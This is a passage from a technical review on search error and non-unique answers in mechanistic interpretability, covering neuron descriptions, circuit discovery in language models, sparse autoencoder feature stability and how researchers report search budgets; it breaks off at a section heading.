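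The two formulas in the last pair have no concept in common. A researcher who relied on beam search would say that the neuron detects streets, while the best formula describes the floors of indoor rooms. But both scores are below 0.04, so neither formula is a good basis for a claim about the neuron.

Search error can also change whether a neuron counts as interpretable. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", which scores 0.036, but "(white AND table) OR sink" scores 0.040. With a cutoff of 0.04, La Rosa and Gilpin's plan to run the exact search only on interpretable neurons would exclude this one because of its beam search score.

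A formula can be misleading even when it ties for the highest IoU. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it contains no evidence for this. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not suggest this. Both formulas have the same IoU, so IoU is not a reason to prefer the second.

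These error rates were measured on one layer in each of three convolutional networks that recognise scenes, using formulas of at most three concepts from a fixed list. They may not hold for other models. The exact search slows down when few positions have a single label, as in the text data that Mu and Andreas used, and in theory long formulas could make it infeasible. La Rosa and Gilpin did not test whether the better formulas help people predict what a neuron will do.

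### Descriptions written by language models

A formula can include only labels from the list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, removed that limit by having a language model write the description. The model is given passages that activate a neuron and writes a sentence about what they share. A second model, given only that sentence and some text, predicts the neuron's activation on each word. The description's score depends on how well these predictions match the real activations.

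A common measure of the match is correlation. Suppose a neuron's activations on four words are 0, 0, 4 and 8. A description that leads the second model to predict 0, 0, 5 and 5 has a correlation of 0.90. A vaguer one that leads it to predict 5, 0, 5 and 5 has a correlation of 0.52.

Nobody knows the best possible score for a description written as a sentence. The candidates are all the sentences a model could write, and changing one word can raise or lower the score by any amount. There is therefore no counterpart to La Rosa and Gilpin's bound, and researchers can only look for a better description. A good description could also score low because a second model interpreted it incorrectly.

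*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model feedback on its descriptions. The system first drafts a broad description from the text that activates a neuron most, splits it into single conditions, and groups similar ones. Each group gets its own description. The model is then given all its earlier attempts with their scores and writes a new one, usually repeating this step for about five rounds.

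They compared the results with and without these rounds in four layers of each of three language models. The averages over layers are:

| Model | Score without refinement | Score with refinement | Descriptions per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2.3 |

Refinement raised the score in all twelve layers, by between 0.05 and 0.10. If these gains hold on new text, the first draft usually had some search error. In a test of 20 neurons from one model, Liu and colleagues found that scores levelled off after about five rounds. The procedure had stopped finding improvements by then, but a different first draft might still lead to a better description.

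### When refinement fits the scorer

Repeated search can raise a score without improving the description. Suppose six descriptions are equally good, each with a true score of 0.50, but measuring them on a finite sample of text shifts each score randomly by about 0.05. The highest of the six measured scores will average about 0.56. A researcher who reports that score will seem to have gained 0.06 from refinement, but the description will average about 0.50 on new text.

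Liu and colleagues score each attempt on text held out from the original drafting. Once those scores guide the next attempt, though, that text is no longer held out. To measure the gain fairly, researchers need separate text that no round has used.

Fresh data may not be enough if the search exploits the scoring method itself. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test in *LINE* because they evaluated their descriptions in several ways. Their method describes neurons in image models, starting with ten category names, five of which already activate the neuron strongly. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. A final step proposes a summary, and the method returns the highest-scoring concept from any round.

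The search for a description of one neuron began with "pool table", which scored 0.88, and "dumbbell", which scored 0.72. The first two rounds produced "parallel bars" and "flat surface", which scored lower. The third produced "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The remaining rounds stayed with gym equipment, repeating "dumbbell" and "barbell", and none of their descriptions scored higher. Unlike beam search, the method can return to any earlier idea, but it still tends to explore around its best one. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that it may miss other things the neuron responds to.

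They compared the final descriptions with the best of the starting names, using 100 neurons in each of six combinations of network and training data.

| Measure | Best starting name | After refinement | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generated image excites the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6 of 6 |
| Extra activation on generated images, in standard deviations | 3.01 | 3.71 | 6 of 6 |
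| Correlation between predicted and real activations on photographs | 0.045 | 0.047 | 3 of 6 |

The first two measures closely resemble the score that the search maximises, and they use the same image generator. Refinement made almost no difference overall on the third measure, which uses real photographs and a separate model to predict the activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to their choice of score, which favours concepts that activate the neuron strongly over ones that predict its whole range of activations. On this account, refinement reduced the search error but left an error that comes from the objective.

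The shared generator also accounts for some of the gain. When the search used a different generator, the first measure fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the second from 3.71 to 3.41, while the correlation hardly changed.

Stopping after ten rounds also leaves some search error. When the search ran for twenty rounds, the best scores kept rising until about the fifteenth. More rounds may not help if the starting names are unrelated to the concept. For a neuron that responds to graduation attire, none of the starting names was related, and the method never found the concept.

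### Explanations that choose input features

Greedy search causes a similar problem in explanations of single predictions. The aim there is to find a small set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the model's answer even if the other features change within a small range.

The standard method is the same greedy deletion that researchers use on circuits. It frees each feature in turn and fixes it again only if freeing it could change the answer. The resulting set is subset-minimal, but which set the method returns depends on the order in which it tests the features.

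Suppose a model adds up its features' contributions and answers "yes" if the total is at least 0. For one input the total is 5. Changing feature *a* could lower it by up to 5, *b* by 2, *c* by 2 and *d* by 1. If the search tries *a* first, it can let only *a* vary without risking a different answer, so the explanation is *b*, *c* and *d*. If it tries *a* last, it lets the other three vary, and the explanation is *a* alone. The two explanations share no features, and one is three times the size of the other.

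Time limits can make these sets larger still. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed up the search by merging neurons that behave alike. They prove that any set that is enough for the reduced network is also enough for the original. With no time limit, their method and the standard one return the same set. With a limit of 100 seconds per handwritten digit, the standard method's sets averaged 409 pixels and theirs averaged 204. Both methods had the same objective, so the extra 205 pixels are search error from stopping too soon.

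They also tested two popular methods that check a set on sampled inputs instead of proving that it is enough to determine the answer. On three image datasets, between 0% and 25% of the sets these methods found were enough. As with circuits, this estimation error can make an explanation too small.

For some models, researchers can find the smallest set without trying every combination. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature, much like the example above. They rank the features by how far each could push the total towards the other answer, then use binary search to find how many of the weakest can be removed. In the example, the ranking is *d*, *b*, *c*, *a*, and the first three can be removed, leaving *a*. This works because each feature's effect is independent of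 the others. In an ordinary network the effects interact, so researchers can't tell from a single ranking which features can be removed, and the number of proofs needed to find the smallest set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

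## Whether differing results are errors or equally good answers

When two searches for the same thing return different answers, one may have missed the optimum, or the objective may have several optima. Méloux and colleagues separated these possibilities by scoring every candidate explanation, which eliminated search error. They did this on very small multilayer perceptrons that they trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

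"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits with zero error in a tiny network that computed exclusive-or. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 valid ways, which gives about 45,500 complete explanations of the network. Starting instead from an algorithm and searching for where the network implements it also gave several answers. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

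All 85 circuits have an optimality gap of zero, so no better search could choose between them. A small example shows where the many readings come from. Let a network compute exclusive-or with two hidden neurons, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output h1 − 2h2:

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If a neuron counts as on when its value is above 0, then h1 computes OR, h2 computes AND, and the output is on when h1 is on and h2 is off. Both "h1 AND NOT h2" and "h1 XOR h2" fit all three rows. The two gates disagree only when h1 is off and h2 is on, which no input produces. More data cannot distinguish them because the table already covers every input.

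Having more than one interpretation is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit is always a faithful interpretation of itself, though a useless one, and that descriptions at different levels of detail can all be faithful. For example, "it sorts the list" and "it swaps neighbours until none are out of order" can both be true of one program. The two gates above, however, are competing descriptions at the same level of detail, and they predict different behaviour from the output neuron if h2 came on alone.

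### Two circuits with little in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a researcher can search again for a different one. Chen and colleagues learned a mask for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty on every connection in the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored the right name higher every time. They shared 96 connections, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

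Even without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starts shared only 20 of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one run. With the penalty, the runs shared 11 of 7,382. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

However, in their own follow-up, the model still scored the right name higher more than 90% of the time with everything except those 11 connections set to zero. Counting connections makes the runs look almost unrelated, although they share a few that produce most of the behavior.

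Chen and colleagues reply that even this core is dispensable. They reduced it to three connections and found that the full model kept at least 99.8% accuracy after removing any one of them, but fell to about 31% after removing any two. When they barred all three, the search failed on the task as a whole but succeeded after they split the sentences by which name comes first. That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right name always occupies the same position after the split, so a circuit could score well just by favouring that position.

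Near-ties are likely because there are so many possible subsets of connections. Suppose each of 30 connections adds a fixed amount between 0 and 1 to the output. There are 2^30, or about a billion, subsets, and their totals lie between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into 3,000 steps of 0.01, at least one step must contain more than 350,000 subsets, whose totals differ by at most 0.01. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result, in which some of the nearly tied subsets also overlap very little. They assume that the connections' effects roughly add up, which is often untrue when components can compensate for one another.

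A looser objective allows more equally good answers. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from several seeds and required each circuit to match all of the model's output probabilities, the two least similar circuits had an overlap (intersection over union) of 34%. When they required only the right answer to the task, the lowest overlap was 6%. So some of the variation in the second case comes from the looser objective.

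### A specialisation that failed on testing

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the most thorough test of whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, then has to produce the target. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition with words drawn in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

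A researcher who had run ACDC once per band would have had good reason to report specialised circuits, with additional machinery for rare words. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by just 37% on average. Circuits for rarer words were larger, containing 3.2% of the model's connections in the lowest band and 2.5% in the highest. Circuits from the two lower bands were also 92% accurate on words from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words.

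Repeating the search weakens this conclusion, because two runs in the same band overlapped only slightly more than runs in different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the connections that appeared in only one condition. They added one band's own connections to the strict core (the connections found in all five conditions) and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

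| Model size | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The gain on other frequency bands was 81–97% of the gain on the same band, while adding the same number of random connections gained at most 0.03. The supposedly specific connections were also unstable, since 87–93% of them appeared in only one of the three runs.

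The strict core alone recovered only 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the majority core, meaning the connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. The majority core included the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the copying mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the characteristic attention pattern were also in the strict core.

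In a last test that did not depend on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the full model's internal state at the final position of a sentence from one band and inserted it at the same stage while the model processed a sentence from another band. Models with more than 70 million parameters then produced the first sentence's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both sentences came from the same band.

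A small but statistically significant advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy remains on the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their method of patching, because it disappeared when they patched with zeros and was no longer significant when they patched with averages. This argument is weak in the case of the larger models, which barely work when patched with zeros. The circuits may still be slightly specialised. They may also specialise in which word positions they use, which ACDC could not show because it kept or dropped each connection for all positions together. Frequency does affect the layer at which the model settles on its answer, which is later when the words are rare.

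A smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement gave the same main result, a majority core that recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the imbalance in transfer was reversed in four of the five models. So the two patterns that would have best supported the explanation based on rare words are not general effects of word frequency.

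### How greedy pruning turns small differences into different circuits

Suppose connections a and b carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them. Suppose also that ACDC drops a connection if removing it makes the output worse by less than 0.00063. With common words, removing a makes the output worse by 0.00060, so ACDC drops a and must then keep b. With rare words, removing a makes the output worse by 0.00066, so ACDC keeps a and can then drop b. The two circuits differ in two connections because the effect of removing a differed by 0.00006, and each later decision depends on this one.

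If this is the cause, the connections that vary should be close to the cutoff. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by ranking all connections with EAP-IG, the averaged attribution score. For a circuit with 1,000 connections, they checked whether each one ranked in the top 1,000. Between 59% and 84% of the connections specific to one band ranked below that cutoff, while the core connections were typically in the top half.

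On this account, the circuits are nearly equally good answers, and ACDC picks among them almost arbitrarily. But they aren't necessarily optimal, because Li and Janson's smaller circuits show that ACDC can keep unnecessary connections. Every circuit in a tied group may therefore contain search error.

### Why source-level evaluation hides the differences

Researchers can test a circuit at two levels. Suppose an attention head sends its output to ten later components, and a circuit includes only one of these connections, or edges. Edge-level evaluation leaves that connection intact and patches the other nine. Source-level evaluation leaves all ten intact, because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most circuit studies use something like source-level evaluation.

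In the largest model, the strict core got about 12% of the answers right under edge-level evaluation and about 97% under source-level evaluation. In the smallest model, its accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation. The extra accuracy comes from connections that the search had rejected.

Source-level scores are therefore a poor way to compare circuits. They can make a circuit with large parts missing look complete, and they can't distinguish two circuits that select different connections from the same heads. A researcher could see that two circuits list different connections, get a high score for each, and never discover that most of those connections were interchangeable.

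### Whether these tests can find a real difference

A finding of no difference means little if the tests could not have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. If it began with the other, the model had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLP layers impaired recall but not copying, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

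The same procedure then found the difference in all six. Circuits from repeated runs on one rule overlapped by 79% and were interchangeable. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and adding the connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. The control shows that the tests can detect two fully separate routes in a four-layer model. It is weaker evidence that they can detect partial specialisation in a large pretrained model.

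*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) describes what may be a natural case. Sun estimated the effect of patching each connection in Gemma-2-2B on addition problems whose numbers had one to eight digits each, then compared the rankings of connections. The problems fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, and accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. The method has no greedy step, so the tie-breaking described above cannot explain the result. But comparing rankings only compares structure. Exchanging circuits between the families would better test whether the model adds in different ways.

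### How many dictionary features return with a new seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random seeds raise the same problem. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. For SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. When they trained nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

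Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and estimated that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The averages of 30% and 75% measure nearly the same thing, the chance that a feature in one SAE has a match in another. Three differences between the studies help to explain the gap:

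- **Dictionary size.** The Llama dictionary was eight times as large. Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia that larger dictionaries agree less. Larger dictionaries have room for more rare features, and both studies found that features which seldom fire tend to be less reproducible.
- **Matching rule.** Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the features' dictionary (decoder) directions, and required a similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose required this of the encoder directions too, and both comparisons had to give the same partner. Under the second rule, a feature with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 does not count.
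- **Model.** The Llama SAEs agreed much less than those for smaller models, even when the number of features was the same multiple of the number of dimensions.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict measure, which makes such comparisons easier. Both studies tried pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour and forcing a one-to-one pairing, and got nearly the same result, so this part of the matching rule hardly matters. No comparison changes the three differences one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

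Some of the disagreement between seeds is search error from stopping too early. In both studies, longer training brought the runs closer together. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training of the same kind would probably not remove the remaining disagreement.

Agreement does not prove that SAEs are good. ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had almost no unstable features but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. Still, researchers can learn something from agreement that they cannot learn from plausible descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features mostly disappeared, yet automatic feature descriptions could still score highly.

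### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable feature may be one way of dividing up something that every run finds. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

The best match for any direction has a similarity of ⅔, which is below 0.7, so the two SAEs share no features. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so combinations of either set can produce exactly the same points.

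Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The unstable features in each run were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run described another run's unstable features nearly as well as that run's own dimensions did. This is weaker evidence than the example suggests, because the unstable features still occupied about 60% of the available dimensions by the paper's measure (roughly 450 to 500 of 768), and two sets that large will overlap a lot anyway.

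They also showed that the mechanism can work, using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and SAEs recovered these almost perfectly from every seed. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and each reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 were still true features of the data, and a separate analysis of what the stable features left unexplained partly recovered them. So when runs disagree in this way, there can still be a right answer that the usual objective does not single out.

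Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable features.

### Whether matching features have the same effect

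Similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. If δ1 and δ2 are the two changes, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ2 − δ1‖² / Σ‖δ1‖²

where the sums run over images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the first.

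The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed, so a count of shared features based on that cutoff would have been far too high.

Two features can point the same way but fire on different parts of an image or with different strengths. At the layer where the features sit, the error works out as

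1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the firing patterns, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, the error is 0.67, which is a clear failure despite the almost identical directions.

Li also tried to reproduce a feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. Where the match was weak, this worked at most 11 times in any setting, out of hundreds or thousands of pairs. This is evidence against the idea that unstable features are interchangeable mixtures within a common subspace. The features in two dictionaries may cover the same dimensions without firing on the same inputs. But these were vision models, with SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so the result may not carry over to GPT-2.

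### A test for telling the cases apart

These studies suggest a procedure for a researcher who has two different results:

1. **Compare their scores.** Use the same objective and the same patching, on inputs that neither search has seen, and compare circuits of similar size. If one is better by more than the variation between samples, the other contains search error. If they tie, both may still fall short of the optimum.
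2. **Exchange parts.** Run each circuit on the other's inputs, and add the parts that appear in only one result to the parts they have in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found cases in Llama-3.1-8B where circuits transferred both ways, one way or not at all. In the one-way case, a circuit for sums with three numbers also handled two, but not the reverse. One-way transfer can also be an effect of size, as it seems to have been for the copying circuits.
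3. **Compare their predictions under intervention.** Find a change to the network for which the two explanations predict different outcomes, and make it.

The third step distinguishes between the two readings of the exclusive-or network. If we force h1 to 0 and h2 to 1, "h1 AND NOT h2" predicts that the output will be off, while "h1 exclusive-or h2" predicts that it will be on. The network gives 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as off, so "h1 AND NOT h2" is right about this case.

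| Scores | Exchange | Intervention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is clearly better | Not needed | Not needed | Search error in the worse result |
| Tied | Works both ways | Same outcomes | Equally good answers that describe one mechanism |
| Tied, each on its own inputs | Fails | Each result predicts its own inputs | Two mechanisms |
| Tied | Works or fails | Only one result predicts the outcome | The objective was too weak to reject the other |

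Interventions can also mislead. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions, often unstated, that researchers make when they patch activations. One is that patching does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. The forced state in the exclusive-or example never occurs on real input, so someone who only wants to predict the network's ordinary behaviour could reasonably ignore the result.

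Less compute-intensive substitutes for the third step can also fail. Li found that comparing what two features add at their own layer predicted the result of the full test for nearly every pair. But one pair passed this comparison with an error of 0.18 and failed the full test with an error of 0.45, and the same happened on new images.

Few published disagreements have been through all three steps. The one over the copying circuits has, and those circuits look like equally good answers. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the John-and-Mary task are equally accurate, but that cannot show whether they follow the same rules through different connections or follow different rules that happen to pick the same name.

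## How researchers should report search error

Readers can't tell from a published circuit alone whether the search would return it again on slightly different data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result, and that researchers should publish it with a measure of its uncertainty. They tested how much this uncertainty matters for EAP-IG, which scores connections by averaging gradients and then uses the scores to select a circuit.

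### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

In one study, researchers searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the John-and-Mary, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks. To imitate the effect of a different sample, they randomly resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and reran the whole search each time. They also tried newly generated datasets and rephrased prompts.

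In the table, overlap is the intersection over union of the circuits' connections. Error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. Méloux and colleagues did not rephrase the agreement prompts, so the last two columns average only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover.

| What changed | Overlap | Error | Overlap, shared combinations | Error, shared combinations |
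|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The averages combine very different results. On resampled data, overlap was 0.33 for greater-than on the instruction-tuned Llama but 1.00 for agreement on GPT-2 Small, where the search typically selected only one connection.

The search settings also affected which circuit was found. For the greater-than task on the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and patching. Six of the circuits had an error of 19–20%, but one of those six shared only 9% of its connections with the most central circuit of the seven. On GPT-2 Small, they varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the same task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least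 one circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

In the noise experiment, the contrasting input was the original input with random noise added, at nine strengths. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2.

Many of these circuits were tiny and did the task badly, so the results may not carry over to larger, more faithful ones. On the John-and-Mary task, five of the settings produced circuits with 3 to 12 connections for the instruction-tuned Llama, all with an error of 69%. Since the error stayed the same when the circuit quadrupled in size, it seems that none of these circuits accounted for much of the model's performance on the task. In small circuits, a difference of one connection also lowers the overlap substantially. Two circuits of seven connections that share six have an overlap of 6/8,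 or 0.75.

### Which of this variation is search error

The variation on resampled data is mostly estimation error, because only the sample changes. Méloux and colleagues traced this variation to the scores of individual connections. Even when they patched each connection exactly, the standard deviation of its effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

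Suppose two connections have true average scores of 1.00 and 1.05, and each score has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs. Averaging over 100 inputs leaves a standard error of 0.10 on each score and, if the errors are independent, about 0.14 on the difference. The sample will then put the two connections in the wrong order about 36% of the time. When the cutoff for the circuit falls between them, the wrong order changes which connection is included.

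New datasets gave steadier circuits than resampled ones. On the John-and-Mary task with the base Llama model, the average error was 0.15 on new data and 0.66 on resampled data. This is surprising because new datasets should vary at least as much as resampled ones, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

Changing the strength of the noise, or the kind of value that patching inserts, changes the objective. Two circuits can differ for this reason without either containing an error. Changing only how the scores are estimated changes the procedure. If one method then finds a circuit of the same size that does worse on the same test, that circuit contains search error. If the two circuits do equally well, the difference may be due to non-uniqueness.

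More data would not remove all the error in attribution scores either. A linear estimate can be wrong about a connection on every input, and a researcher who uses such estimates to search for a faithful circuit will miss better ones. None of these experiments compares a circuit with the best one available, so none measures how much faithfulness is lost this way. Méloux and colleagues also warn that unstable circuits are consistent with non-uniqueness but do not prove it.

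They ask researchers to report the average overlap between circuits and the variation in the circuits' error, using at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. Researchers should also justify their settings, disclose when a mechanism appears under only one setting, and test other kinds of patching. These checks would expose a good deal of estimation error, but a circuit could pass them all and still be several times larger than necessary.

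### What to report about the search itself

The scheme below combines published advice with inferences from the evidence on each kind of search. No single source proposes all of it.

| What to report | What it can reveal | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective value and search budget | Whether a rival result is better or only had more computing time | Almost nothing | Published for tuning models; extended here to circuits and features |
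| Spread over seeds, orderings and restarts | Dependence on chance and arbitrary choices | One search per run | Published for seeds; inferred for orderings and restarts |
| Best score as a function of budget | Whether the search was still improving when it stopped | Nothing extra if the runs are saved | Published for tuning models |
| Result of a second search method | A minimum size for the optimality gap | Another search under the same test | Inferred |
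| Exact optimum on a reduced problem, or a bound | The gap itself on the reduced problem, or its maximum size | Rises steeply with the size of the problem | Published for bounds; inferred for reduced problems |
| Recovery of planted answers | Whether the method finds a known mechanism | Hours to train each network, or a download | Published |
| Objective and final test, separately | Objective error | Small for circuits, large for studies with people | Inferred from published tests |
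| Score on held-out inputs | A score inflated by choosing among many candidates | Extra data and one more evaluation | Published for choosing among noisy scores |

The search budget is the easiest item to report, but papers often omit it. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference and found that only 10% gave the number of settings tried and only 8% gave the range searched. For a circuit search, a useful unit is the number of times the search ran the network, since this does not depend on the hardware.

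Researchers should report the budget the search actually used. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) describes checks of 121 proofs about small circuits of exclusive-or gates, each meant to show that no smaller circuit existed. Four checks exceeded a time limit, and Pandey nearly reported those proofs as resisting verification. Without the limit, all four passed in 333 to 440 seconds. The software had also stopped one check after 123 seconds, although the stated limit was 150.

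In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring how much results vary across seeds by running a method several times and averaging the similarity between every pair of results. They also ask researchers to report fragile findings along with robust ones.

Averages can hide this fragility. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied the scores that language models give to descriptions of SAE features. For one common score on Pythia-160M, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but for three of the four scores, the ten best features from two random choices of texts overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less.

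Their checklist covers the text collection, how examples were chosen, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. Comparing the descriptions is no substitute, because their wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

### How many restarts are enough

Suppose each restart finds the best optimum with probability 0.1. If the restarts are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is

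(1 − 0.1)ⁿ = 0.9ⁿ

A search with five restarts misses it 59% of the time, and a researcher needs 29 restarts to bring that chance below 5%.

In practice, nobody knows the probability in advance. If n restarts find nothing better, a researcher can rule out with 95% confidence only those better optima that each restart had more than a

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

chance of finding. For five restarts this is 45%, so they say little about an optimum that is even moderately hard to reach. For 29 restarts it is about 10%.

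The calculation also assumes that every restart can reach the best optimum. On the exclusive-or network described earlier, a researcher who tried a thousand orders of greedy deletion would get the same five components every time, even though four of them are unnecessary. Attribution patching can have a similar bias, because a connection whose gradient is zero gets a score of zero in every run. Agreement between runs shows that a procedure is repeatable, but the runs may all make the same error.

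### Plotting the score against the budget

Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the best score a researcher should expect from one run, two runs, and so on. The probability that the best of n independent runs scores at most v is

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one run ≤ v)ⁿ

which is the restart calculation again, with "misses the best optimum" replaced by "scores at most v".

This method was developed for tuning models, where the number of trials can change which model looks better. In one comparison, a simple classifier was ahead when each model had up to ten trials, and a neural network was ahead when each had more. Reporting only the final scores would have hidden this change.

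Suppose four restarts of a circuit search give faithfulness scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. The expected score of one restart is the average, 0.70. Of the six possible pairs of restarts, three have a best score of 0.70 and three have a best score of 0.80, so the expected best of two is 0.75. The expected best of three is 0.775, and the best of all four is 0.80. The expected best score is still rising at four restarts, so the search probably stopped too early.

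This version of the calculation comes from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula can count the same run twice, which gives 0.7375 for the best of two here, and Tang and colleagues prove that its estimates tend to be too low. They also found that a common way of adding 95% confidence intervals worked badly. With 50 runs, the intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides exact confidence bands for these curves.

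If the curve is flat, more runs of the same kind are unlikely to help, but the search may still have missed the optimum, for the same reason that it can miss it despite agreement.

### Looking for a better answer

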